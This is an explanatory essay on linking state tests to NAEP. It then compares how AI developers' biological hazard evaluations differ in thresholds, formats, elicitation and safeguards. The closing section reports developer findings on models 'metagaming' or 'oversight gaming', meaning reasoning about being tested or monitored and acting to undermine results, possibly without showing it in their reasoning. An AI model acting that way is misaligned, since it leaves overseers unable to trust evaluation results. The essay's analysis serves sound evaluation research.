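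An unbalanced block can give one state a lead over another, as an invented example shows. A national mathematics test has 40 questions, 10 in each of four areas, and all four areas are equally hard for the nation as a whole. The embedded block has 10 questions on numbers and 10 on algebra. Schools in state A teach algebra in eighth grade. Schools in state B spend that time on data analysis and teach algebra a year later.

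| Average share answered correctly | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Algebra | 70% | 40% |
| Geometry | 50% | 50% |
| Data analysis | 40% | 70% |
| Whole national test | 55% | 55% |
| Embedded block | 65% | 50% |

The states are equal on the national test, but state A leads by 15 percentage points on the block. Testing more students or adding more questions on numbers and algebra would not reduce the gap. Adjusting for the block's difficulty would not help either, because the adjustment would apply equally to both states. A block with five questions from each area would give both states the correct 55 percent.

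With an item bank, each state could choose its own 20 questions. State A would pick numbers and algebra, state B would pick numbers and data analysis, and both would score 65 percent without cheating. The National Research Council pointed out that simply matching the questions to a state's curriculum would probably bias its scores upward.

Balanced coverage does not remove all the error in a short test. Two students who are equally good at mathematics overall will do well on different questions, so a student's score depends partly on which questions are in the block. Much of this variation averages out over a long test, but less does over 20 questions.

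### The committee's conclusions on individual scores

The National Research Council stated three conclusions. In substance, they were:

1. Embedding part of a national test in state tests "will not provide valid, reliable, and comparable national scores for individual students" under either of two conditions: (a) the embedded material differs substantially from the national test in content, format or administration, or (b) the state and national programmes differ substantially in context or administration, in ways that change how students respond to the embedded questions.
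2. A national test designed for individual scores can provide a common measure if states give the whole test under standard conditions, which must be the same in every state and consistent with how the test was standardized. States may give their own questions close in time and count some national questions toward the state score. This may take less time than two overlapping tests.
3. Embedding reduces testing time and appears more efficient than giving two tests, but in practice it is often complex and burdensome, and it may compromise test security.

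The committee expected scores from embedded questions to be imprecise and biased, with the bias varying among population groups and among schools with different curricula. It advised against using the questions to estimate individual scores on an incomplete national test "under most circumstances". It made no recommendations for improving the method because the obstacles were so numerous, and some were intractable.

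The committee's first conclusion would not apply if state and national tests became similar enough. In 1999 the committee saw little sign of this happening. It also noted that as the tests became more alike, both the obstacle to embedding and the need for it would shrink.

States later moved partly in this direction by adopting the Common Core, a shared set of standards for mathematics and English. Two groups of states developed tests based on it. Perie (2020) explained in *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* that comparable results would also have required the same detailed test plans and the same definition of proficiency. The groups did not agree on these, and their scores are not interchangeable.

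### Scores for schools, districts and states

The committee had nine months for its study and considered group results only briefly. It did not conclude whether embedding could produce valid national scores for schools, districts or states. As with links, averaging scores across a group reduces random errors but not errors that the whole group shares. The National Research Council's *Common Measures for Purposes Other Than Individual Scores* noted that a state could also give different blocks of questions to different students, as NAEP does, so that the blocks together covered the whole assessment.

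Shared errors can come from the date of a test or from rules on whom to test. In some states, including California and New Mexico, more than 20 percent of students had limited English, and most states let schools or local committees decide whether to exclude these students.

The committee was more hopeful about using embedding to compare the difficulty of states' standards. In one state, 84 percent of eighth-graders met their state's mathematics standard, while in another 13 percent did. Mark Musick of the Southern Regional Education Board asked whether students' knowledge could differ that much, or whether one state had set a lower standard. Louisiana checked its own standards by including published NAEP blocks in a trial of its new test. Researchers placed both sets of questions on one scale and judged the state's standards at least as difficult as NAEP's.

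The committee called this a relatively undemanding use of embedding. Two standards can be equally difficult even if the tests measure different things, and nobody has to estimate how a particular student or school would do on the rest of NAEP.

States also wanted to use embedding to estimate NAEP results for years without a NAEP assessment, and to check whether gains on their own tests were real. The committee left open whether embedded questions would be useful for such checks. Koretz and Béguin returned to the idea in 2010 and proposed that states include audit questions in high-stakes tests to detect score inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes the first three trials, which used mathematics tests whose scores researchers already knew were inflated. The audit questions often worked as expected, even though the trials were biased against detecting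 inflation.

### Which obstacles could states overcome?

Imprecision depends partly on test length, and the committee's main figure probably overstates the imprecision. The committee used McLaughlin's margin of error for individual NAEP scores to calculate that about 70 percent of students would get the correct achievement level, 14 percent a level that was too low and 16 percent one that was too high. But most of that error came from predicting NAEP scores from state scores, which is unnecessary for students who answer NAEP blocks. McLaughlin's figures for NAEP's measurement error alone imply that roughly 80 percent would get the correct level, assuming the blocks represent NAEP fairly and students respond to them as they would on NAEP itself.

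Using six blocks instead of three would raise the figure to between 85 and 90 percent, but the test would take 90 to 150 minutes, at least as long as Clinton's proposed test. Designers could also make the blocks more balanced, but a balanced set of NAEP-like questions long enough to score each child would essentially be the national test that embedding was supposed to replace.

Fixed placement would reduce context effects. The National Research Council recommended keeping each block of national questions intact and in the same position, with the same directions, in tests of similar length and difficulty, though it could not guarantee that this would eliminate the effects. States could also agree on a testing date. These changes are feasible, but each takes away some of the local control that made embedding attractive.

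Keeping the questions secret would be hard. Every use of a secure NAEP block exposes it to more teachers, and lessons built around its questions could distort both the state's scores and NAEP's trends. New blocks each year would limit this distortion, but developers would have to make them equivalent to the old ones, and states would have to use them at about the same time.

Differences in stakes are the hardest to remove because they come from what states do with the results. If one state requires a passing score for graduation and another never shows parents the scores, students may try much harder in the first state even with identical questions and conditions. A separate block with no consequences for students might bring their effort closer to its level on NAEP, but sending national scores home to parents would give the block consequences. The committee thought that differences in use,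 motivation and security "could prove insurmountable". States also cannot choose their questions freely and keep a common measure, although requiring balanced choices would reduce the bias.

Federal rules now accept embedding in a case where most of these differences are smaller. A state that tries out a new test in some of its schools must show every year that the results are comparable to those of its existing test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Demonstration authority application requirements* let the state show this by making questions from one test "a significant portion" of the other, or by giving students both complete tests. Both tests must follow the same state standards, and the state uses both sets of results in the same accountability system, so students and teachers have similar reasons to take them seriously.

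## Links for states and districts since 1999

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave researchers regular NAEP results for every state, which the linkage committee had lacked. Linn and colleagues explained that the law required states to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. States also had to take part in NAEP's reading and mathematics assessments in grades 4 and 8 every other year from 2003. The law aimed to make all students "proficient" by 2014 but let each state define the term.

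The percentages states reported were therefore hard to compare. In 2005, 69 percent of eighth-graders in Idaho and 70 percent in West Virginia were proficient on their own state's mathematics test. On NAEP, 30 percent of Idaho's students reached the proficient level, compared with 17 percent of West Virginia's. West Virginia had probably set a lower standard, and NAEP made it possible to estimate how much lower.

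### Mapping state standards onto the NAEP scale

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) uses distribution matching to place each state's minimum score for "proficient" on the NAEP scale. The latest full results, for 2022, are in Yee and Cramer's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026). According to NCES's technical notes to that study, the statisticians:

1. find the share of students in each NAEP school who met the state's standard on the state's own test;
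2. find the NAEP score that the same share of students in that school reached;
3. combine the results from all the schools into one NAEP equivalent for the state.

For example, if 70 percent of a school's fourth-graders met the state's reading standard and 70 percent scored 241 or higher on NAEP, that school's estimate for the state's standard is 241. The two groups may include different students, but this doesn't matter here because NCES wants to know how demanding the standard is, not which students meet it.

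NCES reports two kinds of error. The standard error measures variation due to chance, such as which students took NAEP. The relative error shows how much the two tests seem to measure different things. If a state's standard corresponds to a NAEP score of 241, the share of students above 241 in each school should be close to the share who met the standard there. When mismatches between the tests account for more than half of the total variation, NCES warns against drawing conclusions without other evidence.

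In 2022, fourth-grade reading standards ranged from 193 in Virginia to 242 in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. In a state with a NAEP mean of 220 and an SD of 35, about 78 percent of students would meet a standard of 193 and about 26 percent a standard of 242. Yee and Cramer compared the highest and lowest standards in three years, using only states with data for all three:

| Grade and subject | Gap in 2013 | Gap in 2019 | Gap in 2022 | Distance from NAEP basic to proficient |
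|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 76 | 38 | 49 | 30 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 49 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Grade 8 reading | 65 | 52 | 49 | 38 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 53 | 45 | 52 | 37 |

The lowest reading standards have risen since 2013, when 26 of 48 states had a fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP's basic level. Two states did in 2022. Most states' standards for "proficient" now fall within NAEP's basic range. Yee and Cramer warned that this does not make NAEP's levels more valid than the states' levels, or mean that states should copy NAEP's.

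NCES left out some states because their tests and NAEP covered different students. It excluded 12 in eighth-grade mathematics, nearly all because many students took a test in a course such as algebra instead of the regular state test, and their states' data mixed the two.

The NAEP levels assigned to state standards are less precise than the mapped scores. NCES gives each standard the highest NAEP level within the margin of error of its score. The fourth-grade reading standards of North Carolina and the District of Columbia both mapped to 233, five points below NAEP's proficient level. NCES classified North Carolina's as basic but the District's as proficient, because the District's score had a wider margin of error that reached 238.

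This rule also affects comparisons with newer figures. NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* put two states' fourth-grade reading standards at the proficient level, down from six in 2022, but most of that drop comes from a difference in method. The preliminary method classifies each standard by its score alone, which would have put only three states at that level in 2022. The one real change was in Oklahoma, whose standard had mapped to 240.

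Oklahoma and Wisconsin lowered their standards and then reported higher proficiency rates in 2024, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. Wisconsin's eighth-grade standards in both subjects mapped to NAEP's proficient level in 2022 but only to basic in the preliminary results for 2024. The mapping is well suited to detecting lowered standards, which raise a state's reported proficiency rate even if no student has learned more.

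### One test with several NAEP equivalents

The mapping also provides new evidence on population invariance, because some states share a test. In 2022, seven states used the complete eighth-grade reading test from the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, one of the two groups that developed Common Core tests. All seven used the same minimum score for proficiency, so a link that worked equally well everywhere would have given them about the same NAEP equivalent. Idaho's was 262 and Vermont's was 273, a difference of about six times its standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In eighth-grade mathematics, the equivalents ranged from 289 in California to 299 in Montana.

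Ercikan's four links might have disagreed because the states used different tests, but the consortium's states all used the same test. NCES suggests that their links may differ because of differences in curriculum and teaching, and because the state test and NAEP cover different content. A conversion table made in Vermont would have put Idaho's reading standard 11 points too high.

Testing conditions can have similar effects. Perie reported that when the other consortium, PARCC, gave its test on computers and on paper in 2015, students who took it on paper did better, by about 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.25 SD in English. The gap halved in the second year and had almost vanished by the third. Anyone who compared a state that used paper with one that used computers in the first year would have mistaken part of the effect of the test format for a difference in achievement.

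NCES avoids the problem for states by making a separate link in each one for each year it studies, so it never has to assume that Vermont's link would work in Idaho. It can do this only because students in both states take NAEP.

### School districts on a NAEP-based scale

NAEP reports results for only a few dozen of the country's thousands of school districts. Researchers who wanted to compare all of them had state test results but no way to put them on the same scale. Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018) built a common scale for grades 3 to 8 in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, using data from 2009 to 2013.

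The researchers first estimated where each district stood within its state. The federal data showed only how many students were at each of the state's performance levels, so they fitted a bell curve to each district's counts, using the same minimum score for each level in every district in the state. Suppose half of a state's students are proficient, but 69 percent of those in one district are. If scores in the district are as spread out as in the state, the district's mean is 0.5 SD above the state's.

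They then used the state's NAEP results to convert the district's position into a NAEP score:

district's estimated NAEP mean = state's NAEP mean + (district's distance from the state mean in SDs ÷ √reliability) × state's NAEP SD

If a district's mean is 0.5 SDs above the state mean on a state test with a reliability of 0.90, and the state has a NAEP mean of 240 and an SD of 30, the district's estimated NAEP mean is 240 + (0.5 ÷ 0.949) × 30, or about 256. Dividing by 0.949, the square root of the reliability, corrects for measurement error, which spreads out students' scores on the state test and so makes the district's lead look smaller in SDs than it is. For grades and years that NAEP did not test, the researchers filled in the state's NAEP results from neighbouring grades and years.

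The formula assumes that districts within a state would have the same relative standing on NAEP as they have on the state test. Reardon and colleagues called this a strong assumption. A district whose lessons follow the state test unusually closely would violate it, and its estimate would be too high.

Score inflation matters less here than it did in Kentucky. If every district's scores rise by the same amount on the state test but not on NAEP, their positions relative to the state mean stay the same, and NAEP still determines the mean. Only inflation that differs between districts distorts the results. Uniform inflation would also affect Reardon, Ho and Min's 2026 comparison of state and NAEP trends, because it compared the two tests' gains directly.

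### Checking the district estimates

As with the NAEP–TIMSS link in Minnesota, the researchers could compare some predictions with actual results. NAEP tests enough students in certain large cities to report results for their districts. Reardon and colleagues had not used those results to make the link, so they compared them with the estimates for 14 to 20 cities, depending on the grade, subject and year. After allowing for sampling error, they found:

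| Group | Average bias, in NAEP points | Typical error, in NAEP points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students, reading | +1.2 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| All students, mathematics | +2.5 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| White students | +0.7 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Black students | +1.8 | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic students | +2.1 | 4.1 | 0.94 |

Across both subjects, the correlation was 0.95, the bias was 1.8 points and the typical error was 4.1 points. The errors for boys and girls were also close to this average, so the link came much closer to population invariance than Linn and Kiplinger's did. The link was less accurate for Asian students, though few cities had enough of them to test it properly.

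The positive bias means that, relative to other districts in their state, these cities did better on the state test than on NAEP. Because the errors in each state average zero by design, the estimates for other districts must be slightly too low on average. The researchers suggested that the bias might come from differences in which students took each test, in content, in motivation, or in score inflation or cheating.

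Cheating explains some of the largest errors. Atlanta's estimates for 2009 were more than 8 points off in three of the four combinations of grade and subject. Investigators later found systematic cheating on that year's state test, so the link had correctly converted wrong state results. By 2011, after the cheating had come to light, Atlanta's errors were about as large as other cities'. Detroit's errors are harder to explain. Of the 216 estimates, 14 were off by more than 8 points, and six of those were for Detroit, spread over all three years.

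A second check covered several thousand districts, many more than the first. These districts gave NWEA's MAP test, which has the same scale nationwide, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the estimates. Much of this agreement did not depend on the link, since the correlation was already 0.87 when the researchers used only each district's position within its own state. The link reduced the share of unexplained variation from about 24 to 14 percent. The districts had also chosen to use MAP, so they may not represent the rest.

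The estimates captured differences between grades well. The correlation between estimated and actual differences from grade 4 to grade 8 was 0.85 in reading and 0.98 in mathematics. The researchers could not tell whether the estimates also captured changes from year to year, because the cities' NAEP trends were too similar to each other.

The errors are small enough for studying broad patterns but too large for a ranking. Even if two cities in different states have the same bias, each estimate still has a remaining error with an SD of about 3.6 points. If those errors are independent, the error in the difference between the cities has an SD of about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be due to the link. The district scale's remaining error is about 0.10 SD, twice the target that the linkage committee gave as an example for comparing two districts. Reardon and colleagues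 advised against ranking districts in different states when their estimated means are close.

Other specialists disagreed about how far to trust the scale. Bolt (2021), in a commentary on the paper, thought the checks gave preliminary support for using the scale in research, and wanted more work on why some districts' estimates were biased. Davison (2021), in another commentary, saw signs that the size of the bias might depend on how high a district scored, though there was not enough data to be sure. He also warned that the checks might support the method only over a limited range of achievement. This concern is serious because large cities do not represent the full range of American districts, and no one can check the estimates for small or rural districts against NAEP.

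In *Aggregate-Level Test-Scale Linking*, Moses and Dorans (2021) asked whether this was a new solution to an old problem. They objected that the scale combines results from tests that measure different things under different conditions. This is a sound reason not to call the scores equated, but it does not show how large the resulting errors are. The comparison with actual NAEP results shows the size of those errors, at least for the cities.

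### How exact a link has to be

State officials want comparable scores for many purposes, such as placing a student who has moved from another state, comparing schools across states, or checking that "college ready" means the same thing everywhere. In a chapter of a National Academy of Education volume on comparability, Perie writes that how similar the tests must be depends on the claim being made. Treating two students' scores as interchangeable requires much stricter conditions than claiming that two tests would rank schools in the same order.

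Perie's clearest case is from Florida. The state considered letting schools replace its high school tests with the ACT or the SAT, both college admissions tests, and converting the results to the state's scale to judge the schools. Researchers found that many students' performance levels would depend on which test they took, in some cases differing by as many as four levels on a five-level scale. Schools with many low-performing students would have gained by switching, while schools with many high performers would have done better to keep the state test. Florida dropped the plan. People had feared the same problem in California in the 1990s, but in Florida researchers measured it before any school could exploit it.

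The same link can be good enough for one decision and not for another. The companies behind the SAT and ACT publish national tables that match scores on the two tests, but warn that a student will not necessarily get the matching score. Linn and colleagues reported that when researchers made separate tables from the applicants to two colleges, the SAT scores matched to the same ACT score differed by up to 40 points on a scale of 400 to 1600. An error that large would badly distort a comparison of the average applicant at each college, but it made little difference to decisions about applicants near the colleges' minimum scores. Using the national table instead of the college's own changed the consistency of those decisions by only about 0.01, because each applicant's score already contained other errors at least as large.

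As in the Anchor Test Study, the link was less harmful for individuals than for averages, because each college's applicants shared the same error.

Linn and colleagues recommended giving the same students both tests and describing how the scores are related, including how the relationship differs between groups. This would replace the search for a conversion table, and with it the "search for a grail" that linking dissimilar tests had become. If boys and girls with the same state score have different NAEP scores, a conversion table fails, but researchers describing the relationship can report that difference as a finding.

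That proposal was credible because all three researchers had worked on links between state tests and NAEP. It suits researchers who want to know what a state test measures, but it doesn't help an official who has to compare two people using their scores on different tests and can't retest them.

In *Most Measures are Still Uncommon*, Twing and Tognolini started from that official's problem. They pointed out that well-established studies reach different conclusions about whether linking works, contrasting the Anchor Test Study with the studies that followed Clinton's proposal. They described a method commonly used in Australia to link different states' tests, and argued that a similar link would be better than none in one situation in India. Their own trial of the method had mixed results.

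Their argument is strongest when someone is going to compare the scores anyway. Treating 70 percent on one test as equal to 70 percent on another is also a link, and usually a worse one than a statistician would make. But if people would otherwise recognize that two scores are not comparable, an imperfect conversion table can be worse than none, because it can lead them to make decisions they would have avoided. Officials in Florida did not need to accept a flawed link because they could keep using one test for every school.

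In *Uncommon Measures Revisited*, Dorans (2020) was more worried about this kind of misuse. Responding to what he called the "continuing proliferation" of linking studies, he restated the linkage committee's conclusions about state tests and NAEP. He also stressed that the features of the testing situation affect what kind of link is possible. Many of the new links serve purposes the committee had not ruled out, so the number of studies alone does not show that the committee was wrong.

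### Whether later work overturned the verdict

None of this work contradicts the committee's finding on individual scores. NCES maps standards and the district scale covers averages, but neither produces a NAEP score for an individual child. Reardon and colleagues said they were not trying to estimate students' scores and did not intend their results for high-stakes accountability. Florida's experience also supports the finding, because the state's plan relied on converted scores to classify students and schools, and those scores classified them poorly.

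The district scale narrows the committee's first conclusion, that no single scale could be used to compare the full array of state and commercial tests. It puts results from all 50 states' tests on one scale, and its errors in the large cities are modest. The committee had not ruled out linking group averages, but it had little evidence that such links would work for districts. Researchers now have that evidence for large cities. They have also estimated the error, which is too large for comparing districts with similar averages.

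The later links depend on an existing national test, though the opponents of Clinton's tests had hoped to use links instead of a new one. Students in every state already take NAEP, which supplies a new anchor for each state every two years. Without it, statisticians would have to carry old links forward as states changed their tests, or use one state's link in another.

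## How AI developers' hazard tests differ on the same points

AI developers have no equivalent of NAEP. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each choose their own hazard tests, run them on their own models and decide what the results mean. All three test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so those tests are a good place to look for the differences that troubled the linkage committee.

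Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explicitly draw on psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities) and educational assessment, and argue that a score is evidence of a capability only if the tester has a theory of what that capability is. The more specific parallels with the linkage committee's findings are inferences from the developers' documents.

### Thresholds with similar names

Developers compare their results with thresholds they have set themselves, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic described its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI defined its lower threshold in the 2025 card for ChatGPT agent and gave its upper one in that year's edition of its Preparedness Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google now tracks some risks before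 they reach its critical level. Google DeepMind gave the concern behind the critical level in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | CB-1: could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | High: could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Tracked: the risk has become significant |
| Upper level | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Critical: could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Critical: could give meaningful help that adds severe expected harm |

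CB-1 and OpenAI's High describe much the same kind of help. But Google's critical level seems closer to High than to OpenAI's Critical, so matching levels by name would mislead a reader. Statisticians used NAEP to measure how far apart states' definitions of "proficient" were. Doing the same for two developers' thresholds would require a common test, given to all the models under the same conditions.

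A rating doesn't always follow from a score, either. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models' results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both of OpenAI's November models were High for biology and chemistry. That rating alone does not show how far above the threshold either model is, or how the two compare.

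### What the tasks sample

The domain of these tests is everything a person would have to know and do to make a biological weapon. For its upper threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 described a mix of automated tests and tests run by people. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of was a biological sequence design task from May 2026.

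OpenAI also tests other skills. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biological tests for High, another for Critical, and further tests for information only. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes descriptions of several exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, it tries to develop new methods in computational biology, which OpenAI scores separately for accuracy and novelty. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

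Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organizes its tests differently again, assessing the tracked and critical levels separately and adding fixed question sets and testing by outsiders.

Reading tests varied in a similar way, with one publisher emphasizing vocabulary and another comprehension. A model that is good at laboratory troubleshooting but poor at design would look more dangerous on a suite with many troubleshooting questions than on one with few. Hazard tests have a further complication because a weapons project can fail at a single step.

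Suppose a project has five steps. Model A succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, while model B always succeeds at four and never at the fifth. Both average 80 percent, but if the steps are independent, model A completes the whole project about 33 percent of the time and model B never does, unless a person can supply the missing step. The two models would look equally dangerous in a conversion table for average scores. Anthropic avoids this mistake by treating some weaknesses as disqualifying, but this means that readers cannot work out its judgment from an average score.

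Developers also cannot test models on dangerous material, so they use harmless substitutes, or proxy tasks, and infer what a model could do with the dangerous material. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests first checking that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Its example of a passing result is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in scores on those tasks.

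An R² threshold of 0.25 is low by the standards of school testing. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so the prediction errors would still be 87 percent as large as the spread of scores. Three of the four states in McLaughlin's study had correlations above 0.75 with NAEP, and he still considered the links unfit for individual scores. A proxy that barely met the threshold could help researchers choose which tasks to study further, but it would be a poor basis for ranking two models.

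### The same questions in different formats

Developers share some test material but have not always used it in the same way. The research organization FutureHouse published ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory procedures. In 2025 OpenAI rewrote some of them as open-ended questions, while Google DeepMind used a single-choice version in its technical report on Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model the company tests on life-science research, still lists the open-ended version.

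Guessing alone could create a large gap between scores on the two formats. If a model can correctly answer 40 percent of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, it will score about 55 percent on four-option questions but close to 40 percent on open-ended ones. The addendum also lists a virology test with multi-select questions, where any number of the options may be correct. With five options, a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time.

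Statisticians can correct for guessing, but it is harder to correct for the difference between recognizing a good answer and producing one, or for graders who give partial credit differently. The linkage committee found the same problem when it compared multiple-choice tests with written ones. Unlike schools, AI developers can give a model both versions of a test without tiring it, and can start afresh each time so that it doesn't remember the first version during the second.

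Even on the same questions, whether a model is "better than experts" can also depend on the human baseline. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI compared scores on the open-ended protocol questions with two expert results: 42 percent for the median expert and 54 percent for a consensus of experts. A model that scored 48 percent would beat the median expert but not the consensus.

Some developers also run uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without help from a model. These trials test whether a model has reached a threshold more directly than Google's early practice of having experts judge a Gemini model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies used different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, which prevented meaningful comparison.

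They propose a common measure, the uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The ratio depends heavily on how hard the task is for people working alone, so it is doubtful that ratios from different tasks can be compared. If a model raises the average score from 10 to 50 percent on a hard task, the ratio is 5. If it raises the average from 40 to 80 percent on an easier one, the ratio is 2, though the gain is 40 points in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless consider the ratio comparable across tasks because it has no units.

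A trial's difficulty also limits how large the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it can be. Anthropic reported a 2025 trial in which participants averaged 25 percent without AI and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, a ratio of about 2.5. Perfect scores with AI would have raised the ratio only to 4. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern, and no model could have reached it in that trial. Two developers could therefore adopt the same ratio as their threshold and still have very different standards if their trials differ in difficulty.

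### Elicitation and safeguards

Schools try to give every student the same directions and time. AI developers instead try to bring out a model's best performance, and they have many ways to do it: better prompts, software tools, a larger computing budget, or extra training. Jo and Wilson extend the usual formula for a test score to include such effects. In words, it is:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

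Adding questions reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effects of settings and context that stay the same throughout the test. These effects are shared errors, like those that affected every student in a state. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on 30 percent of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will report 30 percent, while a developer that allows five independent attempts and counts a success on any of them will report 83 percent for the same model.

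Readers could correct for some of these differences if developers described their test conditions fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most thorough reports available in spring 2025, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and details of the elicitation conditions.

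Safeguards can change a result more than elicitation. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) assessed several variants of one OpenAI model, all with the same underlying weights. One had no biological safeguards, another lacked only the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology, and others had the full protections ordinary users would encounter.

At first, the variant without classifiers rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often when SecureBio tested it in a similar state. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, as the fully protected variants already did. If a tester counts refusals as failures, the same underlying model can score well or get zero depending on which variant is tested. The linkage committee faced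 a milder version of this problem, because some students left written questions blank even though they knew the material.

Refusals are a good measure of what an ordinary user can obtain from a model, but a misleading one of what the model could do for someone who has removed or evaded its safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. Comparing Fable's results with those of another developer's unprotected model would confuse differences in capability with differences in safeguards.

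Even one developer's results may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets for testing safe responses keep changing. It advises readers generally not to compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards, and instead includes new results for some older models. NAEP's staff reached a similar conclusion after the 1986 reading anomaly. Retesting is harder for schools than for AI developers, because students keep learning after they are first tested, while a developer can test the same model again.

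### Margins of error in small tests

Bio-Probe is based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Using unpublished results is sensible because a model could have learned published ones in training, but it also keeps the test small. If a model answers 70 percent of 21 independent right-or-wrong questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 20 points either way. Models give probabilities on Bio-Probe instead, so its margin would be different, but the small number of results still limits its precision.

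Running the model a hundred times on each experiment would average out the randomness in its answers, but it would not show how the model would do on a different set of 21 experiments. State tests have the same problem when they rely on a few repeated questions to link one year's scale to the next.

Trials with people are usually even less precise. Suppose ten participants work with a model and ten without, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups then extends about 19 points on either side of the estimate. A trial that small could easily miss a substantial effect. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize existing studies for inadequate samples and, in some cases, for lacking control groups.

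They want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also object to treating a result that is not statistically significant as evidence of safety, and would instead require a developer to show that the effect is probably smaller than a limit set in advance. This is stricter than ordinary practice in behavioural science, but missing a dangerous capability may do far more harm than a false alarm.

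Some of the uncertainty in developers' conclusions does not come from sample size. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or experimental evidence about such attacks. Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Neither phrase can be converted into a margin of error on a test, so comparing the two companies' conclusions would be less precise than comparing their scores.

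### What developers gain from a low score

Kentucky's schools received money for high scores, but a developer whose model crosses a hazard threshold may have to pay for stronger security, restrict who can use the model, or delay its release. The developer also selects the tests, decides how hard to try to elicit the capability, and sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, but doing so makes earlier and later ratings harder to compare.

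A developer could get a low score without falsifying anything, by allowing one attempt instead of five or by testing a version of the model that often refuses. A developer has more freedom than California's districts would have had, because it can also write the test.

However, developers' incentives vary by test. OpenAI's addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6 reports tests of beneficial skills, such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, alongside its hazard tests. A company that sells AI to biologists wants high scores on the beneficial tests and may prefer low scores on the hazard tests, although the underlying skills overlap. If beneficial scores rose quickly while hazard scores stayed flat, outsiders would have reason to ask why, as they did when Kentucky's state scores rose faster than its NAEP scores. The cause might be weak elicitation, effective safeguards or a real difference between the skills.

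There is some evidence that developers do not generally understate risk. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High without proof that it had reached that level, and Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1. But a developer that already has the necessary safeguards loses little by applying them to one more model. The temptation to understate risk should be greatest at a threshold that no earlier model has crossed, where a high score would require new safeguards. For Anthropic's biology tests, that threshold is CB-2.

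### Models that suspect a test

The model being tested can also respond to the circumstances of a test. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and not only about the task. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning. The company measures only what appears in the model's written reasoning, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. A model could therefore suspect that it is being tested without OpenAI's measurements detecting it.

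Signs that a model suspects it is being tested do not show that any particular biology score is too low, because the model may still answer exactly as it would elsewhere. Students know when they are taking an exam, and this often makes them try harder.

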